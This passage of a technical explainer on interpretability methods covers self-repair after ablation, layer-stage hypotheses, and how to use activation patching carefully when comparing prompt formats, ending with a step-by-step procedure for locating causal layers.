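This design doesn't work for comparing formats, because a single model applies the same late layers to both. Any difference in what those layers compute must therefore come from the residual streams entering them.

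### Compensation after a removal

Removing a component is an imperfect test of whether its direct contribution matters, because later components often make up for part of the loss. Researchers call this self-repair. When McGrath and colleagues disabled attention in layer 18, attention in layer 20 contributed more to the answer, and some late MLPs suppressed it less. In the middle of the network, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The model showed self-repair even though it was trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and that one theory had proposed as the cause.

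*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) studied single attention heads in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models on ordinary text. It defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct contribution. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. Self-repair occurred across the models, but its size varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing the head raised the correct token's logit.

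Some of this repair doesn't involve any later attention head or MLP. Removing a head usually shortens the final vector, so normalisation divides by a smaller number and enlarges everything that remains. If the scale changes from $\rho$ to $\rho'$ and the head's contribution changes by $\Delta c$ at the old scale, then the logit $z$ changes by

$$\Delta z = \left(\frac{\rho}{\rho'} - 1\right) z + \frac{\rho}{\rho'}\, \Delta c.$$

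Suppose a head contributes 0.5 to a logit of 15, and removing it makes $\rho/\rho'$ equal to 1.02. The remaining 14.5 is then scaled up by 2%, which adds back 0.29, so the logit falls by only 0.21. If the head instead contributed 0.5 to a margin of 2, the margin would fall by 0.47, so using margins avoids most of this effect. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimated that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect.

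Researchers disagree about whether the other repairs involve backups that switch on after damage. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that these repairs mostly don't. They studied four models that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the verdict's margin. The researchers weakened these neurons' signal in steps and then reversed it, rather than simply deleting the neurons.

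A backup that switched on only after a loss would contribute a constant amount at first and then jump. Ahmad and colleagues instead found gradual changes that fitted straight lines. Of 81 downstream components, 68 responded reliably to the signal, and 52 of those counteracted it. On this account, many components always counteract the signal and do so less when it weakens, which looks like repair even though nothing new has switched on. The lines predicted intermediate steps fairly well, but there were too few points to rule out other smooth curves.

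Other results are consistent with both explanations. In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), removing the main heads for a name-prediction task in GPT-2 small raised a backup head's direct contribution from 0.07 to 0.21. The backup head may have become active in response to the removal, or the main heads may have been suppressing it before then. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten heads from Pythia-410M, one at a time, and found that backup heads contributed more, while heads that had been suppressing the answer almost stopped doing so.

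Under either explanation, DLA and removal can disagree about the same layer. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to the margin in format A and nothing in format B, and later components would restore 0.7 if the head were removed. DLA attributes 1.0 of the gap between formats to the head, but removing the head shrinks the gap by only 0.3, because removal measures a damaged model in which later components have compensated. So a small removal effect doesn't prove that the layer didn't help produce the different answer in the intact model.

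### Does depth divide into stages?

A layer's position would suggest its role if every model passed through the same stages at the same depths. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) proposed four such stages, mainly from experiments with GPT-2, Pythia and Phi models. In the first stage, a model combines neighbouring tokens into words and names. In the second, it builds features of the text. In the third, which begins around the middle of the network, it turns these features into candidate next tokens. In the fourth, in the last layers, it sharpens the prediction, partly by suppressing some candidates.

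In one set of experiments, researchers deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones. The models kept 72–95% of their original prediction accuracy, and swapping middle layers did less harm than deleting them. But changing the first layer severely damaged predictions, as did swapping the last two layers in Pythia. Swapping the last two layers in GPT-2 left most predictions intact.

This robustness suggests that few middle layers are indispensable on typical text. It is weaker evidence about a particular pair of formats. Answers that depend on the format may have small margins, which would make them the most likely to change under a small disturbance. Self-repair may also hide some of a deleted layer's usual effect.

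Lad and colleagues warn that the stages overlap and describe averages over many tokens. Even if the stages are real, they apply to both formats. Layer 6 of Llama may lie in a part of the network that combines nearby tokens, but it would do so for both "Q:" and "Answer:", so its position doesn't show that it detects the format.

Later work supports a broad division between early and late layers, but not four separate steps. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) skipped layers in Llama 3.1 70B on ten maths problems. Skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on the model's computations at later tokens, though those layers still mattered for the current prediction. The logit-lens readings also began to approach the final output about halfway through the model. The researchers conclude that the second half mostly refines the next-token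 prediction.

Sandoval's failed patches probably left out the final colon of the Q&A prompt. If late layers matter mainly at the position where the model makes its prediction, patching them at other positions would have little effect, even if what they compute at the final colon is essential. The failures at layers 17–28 are therefore weak evidence that the answer was already fixed.

Csordás and colleagues also trained linear maps from the layers of a smaller Qwen model to those of a deeper one, and found that layers at the same relative depth matched best. This is consistent with both models processing text in a similar order, but it also suggests that deeper models spread similar work over more layers, so an operation may not be confined to a single layer.

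The layers that matter least also differ between models. *Void in Language Models* (2025) used changes in vector length to decide which layers a model could skip. By this measure, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct used only about 30% of its layers on MMLU and rarely used many of the layers between 4 and 17. Llama-3-8B and Mistral had no comparable block of little-used middle layers. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) found that skipping early layers usually disturbed protein models more than skipping late layers did, but skipping layers in the first half of ESM3 had fairly small effects.

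Zhou's hybrids don't show a sharp boundary either. The interaction was 1.67 logits with the boundary at 40% of the depth, 1.80 at 50%, 1.42 at 70%, 0.84 at 90% and 0.34 at the final layer. These numbers measure changes from fine-tuning, not stages of ordinary processing, but they suggest that late computation depends on earlier layers wherever one puts the boundary.

### The case for reading layers anyway

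Halawi and colleagues defend layerwise reading as a fast way to study realistic tasks from the top down, without first analysing every neuron and head. This use doesn't require the method to prove causes. They also argue that a correct logit-lens reading means more than a successful probe, because the lens reads directions the model itself uses for its output.

In their own study, for example, the logit lens pointed to the late layers, and disabling parts of those layers pointed to attention. They then chose five heads using a toy dataset and tested them on 14 other datasets. The layer profile showed where to look, but it would not have justified a causal claim on its own.

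For a single question, two runs of Llama-3.1-8B, one in each format, give lens readings and direct contributions for all 32 layers. Patching each of the model's 1,024 heads separately, in both directions, would take another 2,048 runs.

Rushing and Nanda argue that self-repair doesn't necessarily prevent a search from finding the important components. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so they may still rank highest even when their importance is greatly underestimated. They add that borderline components are more likely to be missed, and that self-repair could be complete on some narrow tasks.

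This defence works best for components that write directly to the logits, and less well for those that act mostly through other components, such as early layers or the two heads that Gao and Gao found by tracing handoffs.

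## Testing a located layer by intervention

A layer profile can suggest where two formats diverge. To show that the answer depends on that layer, researchers have to change something there and see whether the answer changes. They usually do this by activation patching, which copies an activation from a run in one format into a run in the other. Some patches would change the answer in any model, even an untrained one, so a result means little until we know which effects that kind of patch guarantees.

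### Patching in both directions

Suppose a model answers a question correctly in format A and wrongly in format B. The basic experiment takes three runs, as Lincroft, Chan and colleagues explain in *PatchLens* (2026):

1. Run the prompt in format A and save the activations.
2. Run the prompt in format B and record the margin between the right and the wrong answer.
3. Run format B again, but replace the activation at one layer and position with the one saved from format A. The later layers then compute from the replacement.

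Write $M_A$ and $M_B$ for the margins in the two unpatched runs and $M_P$ for the margin in the patched one. A common score is the recovery

$$R = \frac{M_P - M_B}{M_A - M_B}.$$

Recovery is 0 if the patch leaves B's margin unchanged and 1 if it raises B's margin to A's. If A's margin is 2.5 and B's is −1.0, a patched margin of 1.8 gives a recovery of 0.8.

The reverse experiment copies an activation from B's run into A's and checks whether the right answer disappears. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain that the two directions answer different questions. Copying from A to B tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the right answer. Copying from B to A tests whether it is necessary to keep it. Their example uses logical gates. Suppose two heads are active in format A and inactive in format B:

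| What the right answer requires | Copy one head from A to B | Copy one head from B to A |
|---|---|---|
| Either head | Restores the right answer | No effect |
| Both heads | No effect | Removes the right answer |

A researcher who patched only from A to B would find both heads in the first case and neither in the second. In real models, heads that can replace each other, as in self-repair, behave like the first case, and a head that depends on an earlier one behaves like the second.

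"Necessary" has a narrow meaning here, because the patch replaces A's activation with B's instead of deleting it. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves for a simple model that the size of a patching effect doesn't bound the size of a deletion effect, or vice versa. Suppose a component adds its activity directly to the margin. If its activity is 3 in format A and 0 in format B, copying A's activity into B's run raises the margin by 3, but deleting the component from B's run changes nothing. If its activity is 5 in both formats, copying A's activity changes nothing, but deleting the component lowers the margin by 5.

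A successful patch doesn't rule out a role for earlier layers. As Heimersheim and Nanda point out, an activation saved at layer 10 reflects what the earlier layers computed from format A. Copying it can restore the answer even if layer 4 produced the decisive difference.

Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the margin as a measure of a patch's effect, but warn that a patch can seem to work by damaging the model. If the two unpatched runs have margins of 3 and −3, a patch that makes both answers equally unlikely produces a margin of 0 and a recovery of 0.5. Checking the probability of each answer separately would reveal the damage.

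Counting right answers can also exaggerate the differences between layers. Suppose the margin is −1, and patches at three neighbouring layers raise it by 0.9, 1.1 and 0.8. Only the middle patch changes the answer, although all three have similar effects on the margin. Sandoval's finding that only layer 10 repaired the decimal comparison is based on answers, not margins, so it may overstate how much that layer differs from the others.

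### Patches with a guaranteed result

If researchers replace the vectors at every position before the first layer, the model runs the other prompt. If they instead replace the stream at every position with format A's after layer 10, the remaining layers still produce format A's output, because they compute only from that stream. A full replacement therefore gives a recovery of 1 at every layer, provided that the prompts have the same length.

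At the other end of the network, replacing the last position's final vector replaces the output itself.

These facts also fix both ends of the curve when researchers patch only the last position. If both prompts end in a colon, replacing its embedding changes nothing, so recovery starts at 0, and it reaches 1 after the last layer. The curve must rise somewhere in between, and the rise shows the layer where the difference reaches the last position, not the layer that computed it.

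*Look Before You Leap* (2023) reports such an experiment on Pythia-2.8B, using prompts that each contained a text and a question about it. Copying the residual stream from one prompt into another had no effect before layer 13. After layer 27, it gave the first prompt's answer a probability of over 80% among the candidates. The middle layers were more informative because the patched model answered the first prompt's question using the second prompt's text, which the design of the patch doesn't guarantee.

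Patching individual sublayers can reveal steps that patching the whole residual stream does not. *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024) studied how a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct follows an instruction to rely either on the prompt or on its own knowledge. Patching the residual stream showed only that the instruction had taken effect by layer 16. Patching attention outputs showed that layers 13–16 brought in the information and that layer 24 suppressed one of the answers.

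Gao and Gao identified a less obvious case in which an intervention's result is guaranteed. They swapped the two labels throughout a prompt of labelled sentences, then copied the label tokens' keys and values in every layer from the swapped run into the original run. In Qwen3-4B this changed the margin by −7.18 nats, exactly as much as running the swapped prompt did.

If a patch supplies the swapped run's keys and values in every layer at the positions where the prompts differ, the output at every other position must match the swapped run. Each of these other positions starts with the same token in both prompts, so its query in the first layer matches. The keys and values it attends to also match, because they come either from unchanged positions or from the patch. Its output from that layer therefore matches too, and the same argument applies to each later layer. This proof holds even for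 a transformer with random weights.

The same patch would also succeed by construction between two formats that differ only in labels of equal length, as long as the last token isn't part of a label. It is a good test of the code, but it doesn't locate anything. Restricted patches are more informative. In Qwen3-4B, copying only the values at the label tokens in layers 21–29 produced 86% of the effect.

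### What an early peak shows

In *It's How You Ask*, a study of gendered phrasing, Van Koevering and Field (2026) found the largest patching effects in the earliest layers. They had GPT-4 rewrite requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters in two styles. One used features that earlier research found more common in women's writing, such as hedges ("maybe") and tag questions ("isn't it?"), and the other was more direct. The hedged requests tended to get plainer and less formal replies.

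To find the layers responsible, Van Koevering and Field ran Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on the hedged prompt in each of 1,034 pairs, replacing one layer's activations with those from the direct prompt. They computed the KL divergence between the patched and unpatched predictions for the next token. The mean was 6.57 at layer 0 and stayed between about 6.4 and 6.6 through layer 7, then fell to 5.89 at layer 15 and 5.44 at layer 22. They conclude that layers 0–7 make the strongest causal contribution.

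The profile is weak evidence for that conclusion. Replacing a prompt's entire state with that of another prompt of equal length would give the same KL at every layer, so we'd expect a nearly flat curve from patches that replace most of the state. The method description omits which positions were patched. KL falls only 17% from layer 0 to layer 22, and its standard deviation across prompts is about 3.5, so the ranking among the first eight layers means little.

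The KL also measures only how far patching moved the prediction, not whether it moved toward the direct version's prediction or became nonsense. Computing the KL between the patched prediction and the direct version's prediction would distinguish these cases, because it would be small only if the transfer succeeded.

Copying activations between paired prompts can produce nonsense because the prompts often differ in length. In one pair, a two-sentence request about a cover letter for a sailing instructor becomes four longer sentences in the hedged version. Copying by position would put many activations on unrelated words. A disturbance in an early layer also has more opportunity to spread because it passes through more layers before it reaches the output.

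As support, Van Koevering and Field point to a probe that identified the style with 96.2% accuracy at layer 1 and 98.8% at layer 5. But the two versions contain different words, so a probe should succeed early whether or not those layers matter for the reply. The patching measure also covers only one token, whereas they wanted to explain the formality and complexity of a whole document.

What the early peak does show is that replacing early states changes the next prediction a lot.

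### Why formats are hard to patch

Patching works most cleanly when two prompts have the same number of tokens and differ in only a few of them. Prompts in different formats rarely meet this condition. A chat template may add a dozen tokens with no counterpart in a bare question, and even a short extra label shifts the position of every later token.

When two prompts differ in length, *reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying models that score replies, cuts the source activations to the target's length and copies them position by position from the start. If the formats' opening labels differ in length, this puts activations on the wrong words, which is probably what happened in Sandoval's layer 10 repair.

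The safest remedy is to choose templates that match token for token. "Question:" and "Problem:" would work if the tokenizer makes each word a single token. *What's in a Name?* (2026), a study of how models interpret drug names, kept only prompts in which the real and invented names had the same number of tokens, which left 168 sets. But the results apply only to pairs that can be matched, which rules out comparing a bare question with a full chat template.

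In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) chose a version of Qwen3-4B partly because it doesn't write out its reasoning before answering, which keeps the tokens between the prompt and the answer in fixed positions.

If the prompts have to differ in length, researchers can match tokens by role. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) divides each prompt into labelled spans, so that "war" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another both count as the subject. For two formats, the spans might be the opening label, the question, the closing label and the final colon, and the words of the question would then match one to one. But a longer label still has no exact counterpart, because matching spans doesn't determine how to copy three tokens' activations into one.

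Researchers can avoid this problem by patching only the shared words and the final colon. If the formats differ only after the question, as with "Answer:" and "A:", patching the question's words can't have any effect. Their activations are identical in both runs, because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. If the formats differ only before the question, the patch tests whether the difference passes through the question's words. A failed patch doesn't rule this out, because later layers can still attend directly to the unpatched label.

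Models like Llama encode position by rotating queries and keys. If the code saves keys after the rotation, a key copied to a new position still encodes its old position, even when the two positions are well matched. Values don't have this problem, because the model doesn't rotate them.

An activation may also not fit its new context. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists this among the reasons a patch can fail even when the hypothesis is right. *Steerable but Not Decodable* steered models with vectors extracted from example prompts, then patched the stream between runs whose vectors came from matching and mismatched templates. Average recovery was only 0.10 to 0.30, although that average includes layers where no one would expect a patch to work.

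Copying a single sublayer's output changes less than replacing the whole residual stream, because it preserves what earlier layers added. But it can miss effects that need several layers, so a failure is less informative than a success.

Finally, a patch may work by carrying over the answer itself. If the activation from a correct run already contains "9.8", copying it could repair the answer without revealing anything about the format. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) includes a control that can be adapted to test this. It also patched from prompts that followed the same rule but used different tokens, so any remaining effect had to come from something the prompts shared. For formats, the source could be a different question in format A, with the right answer in the other position. If the patch still restores the right answer to the original question, it probably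 carries something about the format.

### Early divergence and uneven recovery

Han and colleagues tested whether patching could repair the failures they had found in 677 pairs of school maths problems. For each model, they took the first 60 problems where a new name or a rewritten number had turned a right answer into a wrong one. They replaced the activations at what they call the diverging token positions with those from the original problem, one layer at a time. They also tried setting the output of one attention or MLP sublayer to zero. The table sets these results beside the average layer where the top tokens first differed in problems whose answers became wrong:

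| | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First divergence layer | 9.1 | 13.0 | 17.2 |
| Problems repaired by patching | 3 of 60 | 43 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Problems repaired by zeroing an MLP | 21 of 60 | 46 of 60 | 29 of 60 |

The divergence layer predicted individual failures only slightly better than guessing. It also doesn't predict which models patching can repair, since patching worked almost exclusively in Llama, whose divergence layer lies between those of the other two models.

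Han and colleagues infer that Llama's failures pass through a narrow bottleneck, while those in Mistral and Qwen are spread over many layers or components. The zeroing results suggest a simpler explanation for Llama, which is that many of its wrong answers may have been so close to right that almost any disturbance could flip them. Zeroing an MLP's output adds no information from the original problem, yet it repaired slightly more answers than patching did. On average, zeroing any one of about five different MLPs in Llama could repair the answer to a given problem. A control patch from an unrelated problem would show how often an unrelated disturbance flips a wrong answer.

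Qwen's score of 0 out of 60 is odd for a different reason. If the replaced positions were the changed words and both versions had the same length, replacing their embeddings would restore the original prompt and therefore the original answer. Patching after the first layer should usually have nearly the same effect. The score suggests that the experiment patched other positions or misaligned them. Rewritten numbers caused about two thirds of Qwen's failures, and rewriting "$5" as "5 dollars" can change the number of tokens. Han and colleagues don't explain how they matched positions in such cases.

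They then tried to repair the failures more permanently. One method fine-tuned a few layers chosen from the earlier tests. Another, steering, added the average difference between the activations for the original and altered problems to the model's activations. At best, they repaired 27 of 222 failures in Llama (12.2%), 14 of 195 in Qwen (7.2%) and 16 of 305 in Mistral (5.2%). Directly editing Qwen's MLP weights made performance slightly worse.

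Han and colleagues take the higher rate in Llama as support for their classification. But three models are too few to test whether patching predicts repair, and the difference between Llama and Qwen could be due to chance. Even in Llama, 88% of the failures remained. They fine-tuned layers 3–5 in that model, well before the average divergence layer of 13.0, so the layer where a difference becomes visible may be a poor place to fix it.

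### Three methods, different layers

Liu used a lens, DLA and patching to study the same failure. Each prompt listed eight labelled descriptions, such as "barks, fetches sticks: dog", followed by a new one for the model to label. When all eight examples had the label "cat", the models almost never labelled a new description of a dog correctly. With a balanced mix of labels, they did much better. The two conditions differ in the content of the examples as well as their pattern, so the comparison doesn't isolate format. But every label is a single token, so the labels don't differ in length.

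In Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers, the logit-lens readings for the two conditions first differed significantly at layer 3. In layers 9–11, however, the lens gave the right answer almost every time in both conditions. By layer 14, its accuracy had fallen to 0% with identical labels and 49% with balanced labels.

Liu then copied attention outputs at the final position from the balanced prompt into the prompt with identical labels. Layer 3 was not among the five layers with the largest effects, which were 14, 9, 15, 7 and 10. This patch tested only what attention brings to the final position, so layer 3 may still matter at other positions, for example by processing the labels of the examples.

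Patching the five layers together recovered 89.2% of the gap, although patching the best of them, layer 14, recovered only 6.7% alone. If their effects were additive, the five would have recovered at most 33.5%. Liu also reports that patching all 16 layers recovered 100% and counts this as causal confirmation, but that result was guaranteed because both prompts end in the same token. Once every attention output at that position matches the balanced run, the MLPs there also compute the same values, and the final vectors are identical.

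Pythia-1B, which also has 16 layers, showed a disagreement between DLA and patching:

| Method | Result in Pythia-1B |
|---|---|
| DLA | Largest contributions to the wrong label from one head in layer 10 and one in layer 11 |
| Patching one layer's attention | 47.8% recovery at layer 7, 42.4% at layer 11, 25.9% at layer 10 |
| Patching layers 7, 10 and 11 together | 98.4% recovery |
| Zeroing the heads chosen by DLA | The error remains |

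Layer 7 had the strongest single effect, and it appeared in all ten of the best three-layer combinations. The top heads by direct logit attribution (DLA) were in later layers, as we'd expect if layer 7 works mainly by changing what those layers do. The methods partly agreed, since the layer 10 head that DLA ranked first also had the largest effect of any single head in patching. That head alone recovered only 16.7%, while a group of four heads in layers 7, 8 and 10 recovered 87.6%.

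Zeroing the heads that DLA picked left the probability of "dog" near zero and also made the model less accurate with balanced labels. Liu concludes that the heads promote labels in general and that other paths can produce the error without them. This is compatible with the successful patches, because patching a head supplies its output from the balanced prompt, while zeroing it only removes its output in the failing prompt.

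Rios-Sialer and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they studied how a model chooses between short-term and long-term rewards. A probe predicted the preference most accurately at layer 26 (99.2%). But adding a vector to the residual stream to change the preference worked best at layers 19–22 and much less well from layer 23 on. The layer where a probe is most accurate may therefore come after the layers where an intervention works best.

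### One position or several

A patch can also fail because it changes too little. Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct five examples of a task, such as writing words in capitals, and tried to make it perform a different task by copying in activations from prompts for that task. A probe could identify the task perfectly from the activation at the last token of the examples, but replacing that activation never switched the task at any of the 28 layers. Replacing the activation at the first token of the new question didn't work either.

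Replacing the activations at the output tokens of all five examples together worked for some tasks. At layer 8, copying activations from a prompt for capitalising words into a prompt for repeating them made the model switch to capitalising in 94% of 50 trials. Patching only the input tokens never switched the task. The model apparently gathers information about the task from several examples, so when researchers change only one, the others still indicate the original task.

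The study's title claims more than the experiment shows. Cheng and Zhang tried single replacements at only those two positions, and not at the prompt's final token, where a replacement after the last layer would have to change the next prediction. They tested joint replacements in this model only at layers 8, 12, 14 and 16. Layer 8, the earliest tested, did best, but an even earlier layer might have done as well or better. An early replacement that covers all the examples also comes close to running the other prompt.

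Joint patching worked for few pairs of tasks. Its success rate averaged 16.7% over all 56 pairs, and only seven pairs reached 50%. Small differences in output format could block it. It never worked between two versions of the capitalisation task that differed only in a final period, or between writing a word's length as "5" and as "five", though it worked 90% of the time between "word word" and "word, word".

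So when comparing formats, a null result from patching one position doesn't rule out a layer. The template's effect may be spread over the opening label, the closing label and the line breaks, and patching one leaves the others unchanged. Adding up separate effects can't replace a joint patch. Haklay and colleagues found that effects at different positions can have opposite signs and cancel when summed, and Liu's layers in Llama had a much larger effect together than separately.

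### A procedure

The following steps lead from a pair of formats to a claim about a layer.

1. **Build the pair.** Put the same questions into two templates with equal token counts, the same last token and one difference between them. If the formats of interest differ in several ways, make a separate pair for each. Include questions whose answers change and questions whose answers don't, and set some of both aside for the final test.
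2. **Choose the margin.** Measure it at the first token where the two answers differ, and record it in both formats. If the gap is close to zero, recovery scores will be unstable because the gap is the denominator.
3. **Pick candidate layers.** Use DLA and a lens, with harmless rewordings as the baseline. Treat the results as places to look.
4. **Check the code.** Patching a run with its own activations should change nothing, a test that *Semantic Gravity Wells* also used. Replacing every position should reproduce the other format's output.
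5. **Patch in both directions.** Copy the attention output and the MLP output separately, at matched positions. Test every layer, so that the candidates have something to stand out from. In a 32-layer model this takes 128 patched runs per question for each set of positions.
6. **Separate the layer from what came before it.** Patch the stream at the last position just before the candidate layer, then just after it. If recovery rises from 0.1 to 0.7, the layer's own sublayers account for most of the change at that position.
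7. **Run control patches.** Copy from a harmless rewording, from a different question in the other format, and from randomly chosen heads or layers. When Gao and Gao replaced a sentence with another of the same class and length, no patch moved the margin by more than 0.06 nats.
8. **Patch jointly.** If single patches fail, try several positions or layers together, and compare them with random groups of the same size.
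9. **Repeat the test on the questions set aside**, and on at least one new pair of templates with the same kind of difference.

The results permit different claims:

| Result | Claim |
|---|---|
| The profile differs at a layer, but patches there have no effect | The readings differ at that layer. There is no evidence yet that the answer depends on it. |
| Copying the stream after a layer changes the answer | By that depth, the patched positions contain enough of the difference. An earlier layer may have produced it. |
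| Copying one sublayer's output from A to B restores the answer | That output is sufficient in format B for these questions. |
| Copying it from B to A removes the right answer | Format A's answer depends on that output, and the rest of the model doesn't make up for the change. |
| Only a joint patch works | The claim applies to the group, not to any one layer or position in it. |
| Sublayer patches work in both directions, the layer's own sublayers account for the change, control patches fail and the result holds for new questions | The layer is a causal stage for this pair of formats. |
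| The result also holds for new templates | The claim extends to that kind of format difference. |
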